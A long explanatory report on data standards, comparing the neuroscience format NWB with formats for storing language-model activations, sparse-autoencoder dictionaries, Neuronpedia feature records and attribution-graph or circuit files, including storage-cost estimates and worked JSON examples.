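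NWB now lets anyone open the recordings with current software. DANDI Archive's view that the match shows how valuable standard formats are for long-term preservation is generous, since the data had survived for more than 25 years without NWB and a NASA repository holds the original files. The recalculation also only confirmed an old result. The NWB files contain spikes that the original team had already assigned to cells, so nobody can use them to redo the spike sorting with modern methods.

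### What conversion costs a laboratory

eLife initially rejected Rübel and colleagues' paper. The reviewers thought that the field would benefit from a project like NWB, but agreed that the paper read like an advertisement. They wanted a fairer comparison with the alternatives and a demonstration of the system's advantages, and one asked for evidence that easier access to data had led to new biological insights. The authors appealed, and eLife published a revised version in October 2022.

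One reviewer doubted that a format could do much for reuse, expecting that researchers would always rely heavily on papers and on talking to the people who collected the data. Brodersen and his colleague Colin Akerman, however, reported in a testimonial for DANDI that the standard formats let people navigate a dataset without much help from its authors.

Another reviewer objected that adopting a new standard is expensive for an individual laboratory, while the clearest benefits go to people looking for data to analyse. The reviewer also thought that the paper overstated adoption, because many of the laboratories on its list had probably contributed some test data without using NWB for their daily work. The published paper gives the number of users as more than 53 laboratories and research organisations in one place and more than 36 laboratories in another, but neither figure shows how many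 use NWB every day.

Much of the work of converting recordings to NWB comes from the variety of recording equipment. By 2022, the analysis package SpikeInterface could convert at least 19 manufacturers' formats to NWB. NeuroConv, a Python library, now automates conversion from many formats, and NWB GUIDE, a desktop application, guides researchers through the process without code. These tools can copy the arrays and the equipment's settings, but they cannot recover information that nobody wrote down. NWB's staff have also provided more than 139 individual consultations for 71 institutions and companies.

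Even with this help, a laboratory needs someone who can write and maintain software. In *A Perspective on Neuroscience Data Standardization with Neurodata Without Borders*, Pierré, Pham and colleagues (2024) describe adopting the standard in their own laboratories. They had successes but also faced difficult decisions about software engineering, which most experimental neuroscientists don't train for.

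Laboratories benefit sooner from the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a standard for MRI scans and related data. It consists mainly of rules for naming and arranging files, so the scans can stay in a format that most researchers already use. A laboratory that follows these rules can run ready-made programs such as fMRIPrep, which corrects scans for head movement and prepares them for analysis.

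NWB has more than 35 tools too, by its own count. But some of the most useful, including SpikeInterface, can also read the manufacturers' formats, so a laboratory can use them without converting its data. The reviewer who raised the problem of incentives suggested putting more effort into tools, pointing out that popular analysis software has often led people to adopt its data format.

Another solution, the AqNWB software, avoids conversion by letting recording systems write NWB files directly. Its developers have a grant from NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders. Their project summary calls the usual practice of recording in one format and converting later inefficient and error-prone.

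### The end of the main grant

NWB's main NIH grant provided more than $1 million a year from 2021 until it ended on 28 February 2026. It paid for training, maintenance and support for new recording methods. With the earlier $2 million, the total is roughly $7 million, excluding the Kavli Foundation's contributions and the cost of running DANDI.

In January 2026, Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) warned on a preview version of its website that the loss of funding would lead to the "dissolution of the team" behind the project. Oliver Rübel, one of the grant's two leaders, compared the likely result to a road without maintenance. Existing files and software would work for a while, but nobody would fix faults or extend the standard to new kinds of experiment.

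The grant came from the BRAIN Initiative, a large US neuroscience programme. The Transmitter reports that Congress cut the programme's base allocation by more than half in the 2023 fiscal year, and that later cuts to its other funding made further grants less likely. The budget has since recovered somewhat, reaching $429 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of $108 million (Society for Neuroscience, 2026). However, a bigger budget does not necessarily help a standard. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative*, a call for applications with a June 2026 deadline, offers money for data archives that use appropriate standards but not for creating those standards.

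NWB continued operating after the grant ended. By May 2026, a newer preview of the website no longer had the warning, but it didn't explain why. The project had also extended its July workshop from five days to seven. Neurodata Without Borders' *NeuroDataReHack 2025 Recordings Now Available* (2025) links to a winter 2026 newsletter that mentions additions to the leadership. Some work, including AqNWB, has separate funding. It is unclear whether the team has replaced the main grant or how many of its developers remain.

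### What would carry over to activations

The most useful part of NWB for interpretability is probably the link between an array and a table that describes it. In a file of activations, the table's rows would describe hook points and units instead of electrodes, and could contain the identifiers another laboratory needs to find the same place in the same model. The extension for simulated brain tissue already does something very similar for voltages, which, like activations, come from a computer program.

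Keeping raw and processed data together would also make sense. Spike sorting and sparse autoencoders both turn raw measurements into units that depend on the method, so a researcher who doubts the units needs the original voltages or activations. NWB's extensions would suit interpretability too, because researchers still disagree about which units to use. For example, a team could add a type for the text descriptions from natural language autoencoders without first persuading others that the descriptions are useful.

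NWB's treatment of time would transfer less well. An activation belongs to a token and a layer, and how long the computer took to reach it is usually irrelevant. A program could treat each token as one tick of a clock, but this would be of little use because there are no separate cameras and electrodes to synchronize. The fields for species, surgery and recording equipment would also be unnecessary.

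Converting data should take much less work in interpretability than in neuroscience. Neuroscientists have to convert their data because many companies make recording equipment, each with its own format. Interpretability researchers mostly get activations from a few open-source libraries, such as TransformerLens and NNsight. If the developers of those libraries added a command that saved activations in a standard format, most users would never need to convert anything.

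A validator for model recordings could also check more than the NWB validator, which cannot repeat a measurement in the mouse to check a recorded voltage. If the model's weights are public, the validator could run the same tokens through the model again and compare a sample of the activations with those in the file.

This ability to repeat the measurement also affects how much is worth storing. Nobody can record the same moment in a rat's brain twice, so there is a strong case for keeping everything. Activations from an open model can usually be regenerated, and storing them takes a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers after each one. At 16 bits per number, that is about 262 KB per token, so the residual stream for 1.5 billion tokens would take up about as much space as all the NWB data on DANDI. In many cases, it would be enough to save the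 exact recipe for regenerating the activations and a small sample to check against.

Closed models are an exception because outsiders cannot recompute the activations of a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Once a company deletes an old model's weights, even its own staff can't recompute that model's activations. Recordings from such models would be as irreplaceable as the ones from the Space Shuttle, so storing them in full would be worth the cost.

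## Storing activations and feature dictionaries

With open models, researchers usually share a feature dictionary instead of the activations they trained it on. The dictionary is far smaller, and anyone with the model can use it to extract features from new text. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce its latest set of dictionaries, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That is more than 270 times as much as all the NWB data on DANDI. Other researchers can download the trained dictionaries rather than the stored data.

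### What is in a shared dictionary

Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe each SAE with two formulas:

$$f = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ turn an activation $x$ into a raw score for every feature. JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds its feature's threshold in $\theta$ and sets the rest to zero, which gives the feature values $f$. The decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ contain one direction per feature. The approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value in $f$, plus the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$.

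An SAE of this kind therefore has five arrays. A transcoder has the same five, and some Gemma Scope 2 transcoders have a sixth, which carries part of the input straight to the output.

Each SAE comes with a configuration file, `config.json`, which is worth checking because the accompanying documentation can be wrong. For example, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model describes one folder as containing SAEs for the 270-million-parameter base model. The page's sample code loads layer 12 from that folder, but McDougall and colleagues list only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for it.

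SAELens, a library from the organisation behind Neuronpedia, has the closest thing to a common format. A typical release, such as Hugging Face's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, has a weights file and a settings file, `cfg.json`, for each SAE. But some teams use other formats. Hugging Face's *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, from July 2026, has differently named files meant for another library, dictionary_learning. SAELens can load other formats if someone writes a loader for each, so its wide coverage comes more from these loaders than from teams agreeing on a format.

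### Settings that change the result

During training, the Gemma Scope 2 team divided each activation by a constant $c$, chosen so that the average squared length was 1, and subtracted the decoder bias before encoding. Afterwards they built both steps into the weights. The algebra is short. Multiplying the raw scores by $c$ gives

$$c\left[W_{\text{enc}}\left(\frac{x}{c} - b_{\text{dec}}\right) + b_{\text{enc}}\right] = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + c\,(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}})$$

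The right-hand side is an ordinary encoder with a new bias, applied to the original activation. The thresholds and the decoder bias also need multiplying by $c$, after which users can ignore the scaling.

If a team publishes the weights without this step, users need to know $c$. In an invented example with $c = 100$ and no decoder bias, a feature has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8), a bias of −0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. Dividing the activation (30, 40) by $c$ gives (0.3, 0.4). The feature's score is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the feature is off. Without the scaling, the score is 49.7 and the feature appears strongly active.

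SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes settings for both steps, `normalize_activations` and `apply_b_dec_to_input`. A program that ignored them could skip a necessary step or repeat one that is already in the weights. Other missing information can do similar damage:

| Missing information | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Hook point | The user applies the dictionary at the wrong place in the model |
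| Thresholds | Weak features that should be zero count as active |
| Scaling constant | Biases and thresholds are far too small or too large |
| Whether to subtract the decoder bias | Every feature's score shifts by a fixed amount |
| Changes to the model's weights | The activations differ from those the dictionary learned from |
| Use of a start-of-text marker | The model computes different activations for the same text |

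These errors are easy to miss because an SAE accepts any array with the right number of entries. An example in the SAELens documentation even runs a Gemma SAE on random numbers. Storing a few activations and their correct feature values with the weights would expose most of these errors.

An empty field can be ambiguous too. In one set of configurations on Hugging Face, the normalization field is blank, which could mean that the user should not normalize or that nobody recorded the answer. The SAELens version field is also blank, which matters because version 6 renamed, removed or regrouped many training settings, according to the SAELens migration guide.

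Even a correct entry may not describe how the team trained the dictionary. For example, the BatchTopK training method keeps a fixed average number of features per token across a batch of text, so the features found in one passage depend on the other passages in the batch. To remove that dependence, SAELens saves the trained dictionary as a JumpReLU dictionary with fixed thresholds.

The learning rate and similar settings matter only to someone who wants to retrain the dictionary. The training text does not enter the formulas either, but it matters to anyone using the dictionary, because a dictionary trained on web pages may lack features that the model uses for mathematics. The interpretability company Goodfire released the training text with one of its two SAEs for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, according to its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. For its base-model SAEs, Google says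 only that the text came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data.

Public records do not always agree on these details. Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* describes a dictionary from the original Gemma Scope. It gives the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu", which has no thresholds. It also lists the Pile, a public dataset, whereas *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports training on text like that used for Google's first Gemma models. The Pile may be the text Neuronpedia used to find examples, but the page labels it only "Dataset".

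### Neuronpedia's record of a feature

The weights alone don't tell a reader what feature 253 responds to. Neuronpedia has a separate schema for that, with one record per feature. An invented record for a "Texas" feature might look like this:

```json
{
  "index": 253,
  "examples_quantiles": [
    {
      "quantile_name": "Top activations",
      "examples": [
        {
          "tokens": ["A", " ranch", " near", " Dallas"],
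          "tokens_acts_list": [0, 1.2, 0, 8.5]
        }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "top_logits": [" Texas", " Texan"],
  "bottom_logits": [" Ohio", " Maine"]
}
```

The `index` is the feature's number. `examples_quantiles` contains passages grouped by how strongly they activate the feature. Each group has a name, which can be any text, and a list of examples. The weaker groups are useful because a feature that seems to represent Texas in its strongest examples may respond to cattle or oil in weaker ones.

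The examples show what activates the feature. In each one, `tokens` gives the pieces of text and `tokens_acts_list` gives the feature's activation on each piece. In the invented passage, the feature responds strongly to "Dallas" and weakly to "ranch". `top_logits` and `bottom_logits` describe the feature's effect on the model's answer by listing the output tokens whose scores it directly raises or lowers the most.

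Neuronpedia's schema requires only the index and the examples, and it sets no minimum number of examples, so an empty list would pass. It also doesn't require the two lists in an example to have the same length. Tokens are stored as text instead of token numbers, which can lose information. Neuronpedia's page for feature 79,085 of a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary lists "è£" among its bottom tokens, apparently a garbled fragment of a character.

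The record also has no fields for the model, the hook point, the dictionary or the text that the examples came from. A program has to get the first three from the attribution graph that refers to the record or from the file's address. The graph also contains the text label.

Recording the sample size would also be useful. The Llama page lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.004% of tokens, which would be about 125 tokens in a sample of that size. The page shows no examples, and without the sample size a reader could not tell a rare feature from one that never fires.

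### How much space activations take

Recording one layer of a model takes $N \times d \times b$ bytes, where $N$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of the activation, and $b$ is the number of bytes per entry. For a billion tokens, a 4,096-entry residual stream and two bytes per entry, the total is

$$10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 8.2 \text{ TB}$$

A dictionary allows a much smaller form. Suppose 64 features are active on each token. For each, a file needs the feature's index, at four bytes, and its value, at two:

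$$10^9 \times 64 \times 6 \approx 0.38 \text{ TB}$$

The file of feature activations is about 21 times smaller than the file of raw activations. It is useless without the feature dictionary, but a dictionary with 65,536 features would add only about 1.1 GB at the same precision.

Unlike the compression that NWB uses, this form permanently discards information. According to the Neuronpedia page for the Gemma dictionary, the reconstruction captures 75% of the variance in the activations, with about 80 features active per token. When the evaluators replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, the model's average prediction error rose from 2.94 to 3.05, which means its typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 10%. The page lists a score of 0.99 out of 1 for this result, but the score is relative to a model whose activations at that layer have been wiped out, which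 is a very weak baseline.

A file that stores only feature activations would be adequate for finding passages that activate a known feature. It would be a poor choice for training a new dictionary or a probe, because it lacks whatever the first dictionary missed. Storing the difference between the original activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ would fix this, but the difference has as many entries as $x$, so most of the space saved by not storing $x$ would be lost.

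### What the public can browse and download

Neuronpedia advertises more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and a search over 50 million features and other vectors. Five terabytes of raw recordings would cover about 600 million tokens of a single 4,096-entry layer, but Neuronpedia mostly stores example activations instead. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, March 2025) reports over 3 billion activations for more than 60 million features and similar items, or roughly 50 each.

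The front page's figure of 50 million searchable items is lower than Lin's 2025 count, and Chanin and colleagues report that the site had over 64 million features for Gemma Scope 2 alone by January 2026. The front-page figure may be out of date, or the search may cover only part of the collection.

On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced the newest large addition, 8.6 million neurons from nine models with 1.3 million community explanations. Neuron records don't need dictionaries, encoder weights or thresholds, because neurons are part of the model itself.

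Researchers can access Neuronpedia's data through a public API. Neuronpedia also offers complete downloads for some SAEs and promises most others within about 48 hours of an email (*API and Exports*). Since 2025, anyone has been able to run a private copy of the site and import the public datasets. Lin says that the database schema had been changing significantly from week to week before then, and that the team would be more careful once other people's copies depended on it.

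### Recording a trillion-parameter model

SAELens provides a loose convention for sharing feature dictionaries, but there is none for stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations as raw bytes in files of 10 to 20 GiB. SAELens has its own activation cache. According to its documentation, users should train from the cache with the same settings they used to create it.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026, describes a larger job. The company recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, over 3 billion tokens. The compressed data took up about 33 TB. Goodfire used a modified version of SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, which processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines finished the job in six hours. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example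 of a naive speed, it would have taken about a year.

SGLang gets its speed partly by joining tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and splitting long texts into chunks that it processes separately. Its raw activation arrays therefore don't show which row belongs to which text. Goodfire attached a small record to each array with the details needed to undo this rearrangement. Another part of the software then separated the texts, worked out each token's original position, and wrote one record per text with its identifier and token positions.

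The team also had to avoid slowing the model down, so it copied each array to a spare area of GPU memory, and a separate process moved it to main memory and then to disk while the model kept running. To avoid assembling activations from eight GPUs, the team recorded the residual stream just after the MLP's addition, when the GPUs had already combined their results. These choices saved a lot of engineering but are specific to one place in the model.

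### Keeping the activations or the recipe

A recipe for regenerating activations takes up little space, but a team that trains many dictionaries from it has to run the model again for each one, so storing the activations is often the better choice. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 PiB of activations for the original Gemma Scope, at four bytes per entry. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They would recompute if disk space were limited, if the disks were too slow, or if they knew the exact training settings in advance.

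Whether storing activations is cheaper than regenerating them depends on the hardware and the model. Goodfire's run used about 480 GPU-hours. At illustrative prices of $3 per GPU-hour and $20 per terabyte per month, regenerating the data would cost $1,440 and storing it would cost $660 a month, so storage would be cheaper for only about two months. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that producing 409 GiB of activations from an image generator took about 11 GPU-hours. Training the SAEs took 672 GPU-hours, so the choice between storing and regenerating the activations would have made little difference to the total.

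Teams can also store less by training an SAE on the same activations repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) finds that this can cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in the settings tested, with some loss of accuracy that depends on how much a team reuses the activations.

For sharing with other laboratories, sending the tokens and model weights looks better than sending recorded activations. A billion token IDs at four bytes each take up 4 GB, and the weights of Llama 3.1 8B add about 16 GB. The total is about 1/400 the size of the 8.2 TB recording of one layer, and the recipient can compute every other layer too. Downloading Goodfire's 33 TB over a one-gigabit connection would take about three days, far longer than the original run. However, few laboratories have 80 GPUs to repeat that run.

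Activations can't be regenerated if the model weights or the input data are no longer available. The owner of a model can withdraw its weights, and a dataset streamed from the internet can change or vanish. An archive should therefore keep its own copy of the weights and token IDs where the licences allow it. If they don't, the laboratory has to decide what to record while it still has access. Storing a sample of the activations is also useful for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, because small rounding differences can change which experts the router selects.

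For a closed model, whose activations outsiders cannot regenerate, a company could store the active features for every token and the full activations for a random 1% of tokens. For a billion tokens of one 4,096-entry layer, this would take about 0.47 TB, compared with 8.2 TB for the full activations of every token. Researchers could search the whole collection for known features and use the full activations to measure what the dictionary had missed.

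## Recording circuits as graphs

A feature dictionary lists units that a model may be using, but not how they affect one another as the model produces an answer. Researchers record those effects as graphs. Attribution graphs come closest to having a shared format, a JSON schema that Neuronpedia introduced in 2025. The CircuitKIT library and the MIB benchmark each have their own format for circuits made of model parts such as attention heads.

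### How researchers compute an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, preferably cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In tests on an 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts.

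To study a single prompt, the team therefore builds a local version that reproduces the original outputs exactly. They add whatever the transcoders got wrong as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each token, and the scaling factors in the normalization steps. After that, only multiplication by constants and addition remain between one feature and the next, so the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is a simple product:

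$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's raw score, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The links into a feature add up to its raw score.

The graph has four types of node: active features, input tokens, error terms and possible output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because the method cannot explain where the errors come from.

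Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the software has to prune the graph. It first works out how much each node influences the output along all paths. To do this, it takes the size of every link, ignoring its sign, and rescales the links into each node so that they add up to 1. With the results in a matrix $A$, the total influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

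Suppose the output "Austin" has incoming links with weights of 5 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and 2 from the token "Dallas". Dividing each weight by their sum gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas" and "say a capital" gets none from it, the token's total influence on "Austin" is 0.2 directly plus 1 × 0.5 through "Texas", or 0.7.

The software then keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for a chosen share of the total influence, and prunes the links in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of pruning on one prompt. Their completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

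| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Two laboratories with different thresholds could therefore publish very different pictures of the same computation.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source version of the method. By default, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already makes up 95% of the probability. Its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI, *circuit-tracer*) also lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. The library can save the full graph as a PyTorch file, but it prunes the graph when it creates the JSON files for viewing, so someone who receives only the JSON cannot recover the full graph.

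### What the schema requires

Neuronpedia based its schema on Anthropic's original data formats, according to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. Researchers can paste a graph into a validator on the site, which reports errors and missing fields. These are the main parts of Neuronpedia's schema:

| Part | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the graph | Short name, model, prompt, the prompt's tokens | Creator, date, source transcoders, generator and its version, generation and pruning settings |
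| Each node | Two identifiers, feature number (which can be empty), layer, token position, type, label | Activation, influence |
| Each link | Source, target, weight | None |
| Saved view | The field itself, which can be empty | Pinned nodes, groups of nodes |

Most of the provenance is optional, including the source transcoders, even though the choice of transcoder changes the graph's shape. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. When they used a cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replaced that path. A reader who didn't know which type of transcoder produced each graph could mistake the difference in shape for a difference between two models.

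The generator's name can be ambiguous too. The circuit-tracer paper, the citation on the library's PyPI page and the source of the PyPI package point to three different GitHub accounts. The schema has an optional field for the generator's web address, which would be more informative than its name.

The schema also requires every link to have a weight but doesn't define what the weight measures. A team could calculate influence by another method and its file would still pass validation.

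The schema has no field for the result of an intervention. It does not forbid extra fields, so a team could add one, but other programs would not be able to interpret it.

### The Dallas graph as a file

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The link to their graph contains the real identifiers of the main nodes but no weights. The following four-node version uses those identifiers and the invented weights from the "Austin" example, plus a weight of 6 between "Dallas" and "Texas":

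```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "slug": "dallas-austin",
    "scan": "gemma-2-2b",
    "prompt": "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is",
    "prompt_tokens": ["(start of text)", "Fact", ":", " The",
      " capital", " of", " the", " state", " containing",
      " Dallas", " is"],
    "feature_details": {
      "neuronpedia_source_set": "gemmascope-transcoder-16k"
    }
  },
  "qParams": {},
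  "nodes": [
    {"node_id": "E_26865_9", "jsNodeId": "E_26865-9",
     "feature": null, "layer": "E", "ctx_idx": 9,
     "feature_type": "embedding", "clerp": "Dallas"},
    {"node_id": "20_15589_9", "jsNodeId": "20_15589-0",
     "feature": 121843834, "layer": 20, "ctx_idx": 9,
     "feature_type": "transcoder", "clerp": "Texas"},
    {"node_id": "21_5943_10", "jsNodeId": "21_5943-0",
     "feature": 17793573, "layer": 21, "ctx_idx": 10,
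     "feature_type": "transcoder", "clerp": "say a capital"},
    {"node_id": "27_22605_10", "jsNodeId": "27_22605-10",
     "feature": null, "layer": 27, "ctx_idx": 10,
     "feature_type": "logit", "clerp": "Austin"}
  ],
  "links": [
    {"source": "E_26865_9", "target": "20_15589_9", "weight": 6},
    {"source": "20_15589_9", "target": "27_22605_10", "weight": 5},
    {"source": "21_5943_10", "target": "27_22605_10", "weight": 3},
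    {"source": "E_26865_9", "target": "27_22605_10", "weight": 2}
  ]
}
```

`scan` is the model, `ctx_idx` is the token's position and `clerp` is the label. The identifier `20_15589_9` means feature 15,589 in layer 20, at position 9. The `feature` field contains the paired number that Neuronpedia uses for its own dictionaries.

In the full graph, "Texas" is six features that the researchers grouped by hand. circuit-tracer's viewer keeps such groups in the page's web address, and the schema has a place for them in `qParams`. Grouping reduces the many nodes to a circuit that a person can follow, but a file without groups is still valid.

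The published graph also shows why the dictionary field should be compulsory. Hanna and colleagues write that they used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features, or nearly 100,000 per layer, but all 22 feature nodes selected in the linked graph have numbers below 16,000. One of them, feature 5,943 in layer 21, is in the group for capital cities. Lin describes the feature with the same number and layer in the much smaller `gemmascope-transcoder-16k` set as "cities". The link therefore probably leads to a graph made with the smaller set.

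To test the "Texas" step, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and raised those of the California features from the Oakland prompt to ten times their original value. They limited the change to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This result is much better evidence for the step than the graph alone, but the file has no field for recording it.

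The chart of these probabilities also gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which differs from the wording in the text. A structured record would show which prompt the team used. circuit-tracer already represents each intervention as four values: the layer, the token position, the feature's index and its new activation. A results field could store these values with the prompt, the layer range, the type of patching and the probabilities before and after the intervention.

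### Attention features and the version number

An attribution graph computed with frozen attention leaves out part of the explanation for a model's output. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced the prediction, but not why the model attended to it.

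In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a method from the research group OpenMOSS that also replaces the attention layers with interpretable features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) calls these LORSA features, for low-rank sparse attention. The site can produce graphs with these features for Qwen3-1.7B. It also offers QK tracing, which estimates why a LORSA feature attends from one token to another. Q stands for "query", which comes from the first token, and K for "key", which comes from the second.

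An ordinary link cannot represent attention, which depends on a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The schema therefore gained lists of triples, each with a query node, a key node and a number for their joint contribution. It also gained a field for the LORSA dictionary and a separate collection for pruned nodes that still appear in the QK results.

All the new fields are optional, so older graphs remain valid. However, Neuronpedia's schema is still labeled version 1.0.0, although under the usual numbering convention, adding optional fields would have made it 1.1.0. The schema also has no field for recording which version a graph follows. A program from 2025 could open a new graph and leave out the QK results without warning.

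The schema specifies the triples' contents with `prefixItems`, a keyword that does not exist in the edition of JSON Schema it declares. A validator that follows that edition would check that each triple has three entries, but not that the third is a number.

### Circuits made of heads and neurons

CircuitKIT, a toolkit Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, records circuits for a whole task instead of one prompt. A common test task is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The toolkit's typed record, `CircuitScores`, holds a score for every component at one of two levels of detail, either "node", for whole attention heads and MLPs, or "neuron".

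Test results go into a separate `FaithfulnessReport`, which has the same task, model and algorithm fields as the circuit so that software can match the two. The graph schema has no equivalent of this report.

The algorithm field is essential because different algorithms can find very different circuits. Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Three related methods recovered 60% to 67% of the heads that earlier researchers had identified. Another, CD-T, recovered none of those heads and selected mostly MLPs. Its circuit still scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of how well it reproduced the model's behaviour.

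"Neuron" has two meanings in these records. By default, an MLP neuron is one entry in the vector that the MLP reads from or adds to the residual stream. Under another setting, it is one entry in the longer vector inside the MLP, which is the usual meaning. Readers have to check the settings before comparing neuron numbers.

CircuitKIT cannot yet record features from sparse autoencoders, and it still depends on version 2 of TransformerLens. Its licence allows free research use but prohibits commercial use, which could discourage companies from adopting it.

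The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models, has a simpler format. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for entries to a competition based on the benchmark, specifies one folder per task and model, with a name such as `ioi_gpt2`. The folder can contain either one file with a score for every node or link, or nine files that mark each node or link as inside or outside the circuit. The nine circuits may include at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's links.

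MIB needs several sizes because a method might find good large circuits but poor small ones. It measures the faithfulness $f$ of the circuit $C_k$ at each proportion of links $k$, then estimates two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the circuits do the task well. A CMD near zero means they behave like the full model, including the effects of any parts that make the answer worse.

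The files can be sparse because the benchmark supplies everything else, including the altered prompts for patching. Without the benchmark, a folder called `ioi_gpt2` would not be enough to repeat the experiment.

### What conversion loses

CircuitKIT's record and MIB's files both describe a model's built-in parts, so converting between them is feasible. Converting either to an attribution graph is much harder.

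| Conversion | What is lost or missing |
|---|---|
| CircuitKIT to MIB | The algorithm and its settings |
| MIB to CircuitKIT | The algorithm and its settings, which someone must add, and the exact ranking if the files only mark components as in or out |
| Attribution graph to either | Features, labels, token positions and error nodes |
| Either to attribution graph | The prompt, the features and the links between them |

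Attention heads are the main obstacle because a link in an attribution graph adds up the effects of all routes between two nodes, including routes through different heads. If one head carried information about "Dallas" to the word "is", the file would not show which head it was. A researcher would have to go back to the model to score that head.

Most circuit formats also lose information about token positions, because they have one entry per component. In the Dallas graph, feature 15,589 in layer 20 has two nodes, one at "Dallas" and one at "is", which these formats would merge. The formats reflect how researchers usually look for circuits. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, criticise existing methods for assuming that a circuit is the same at every position.

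Even a complete list of scores can produce different circuits, depending on the selection rule. Suppose three heads have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6, and the circuit can include two. Mueller and colleagues calculate CPR using the heads with the highest scores, here the first and second. For CMD, they use the heads with the largest absolute scores, here the first and third. A converter that turned scores into a circuit would need to record which rule it used.

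Circuit sizes also need a common measure. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing links. If a circuit includes only 192 of a node's 768 neurons, each of those links counts as a quarter. This makes the sizes comparable, but if a record only has scores for whole nodes, readers still can't tell which neurons were important.

### Who writes and reads graph files

Several groups already produce graphs in the Neuronpedia format. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Hanna and Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer as Anthropic fellows, and Decode Research built the Neuronpedia interface. Goodfire uploaded a graph for GPT-2 small, and EleutherAI uploaded one for Gelu-4L, another small model. Both organisations took part in the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues. Neuronpedia also hosts Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can examine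 them without access to the model.

Michael Kenney, who works outside these organisations, has written software that reads the format. His circuit-motifs loads any Neuronpedia-compatible graph and looks for recurring patterns of links, a technique from systems biology. Outside software like this is a better sign that the format works than the thousands of graphs users have generated on the site, which show interest in the tool.

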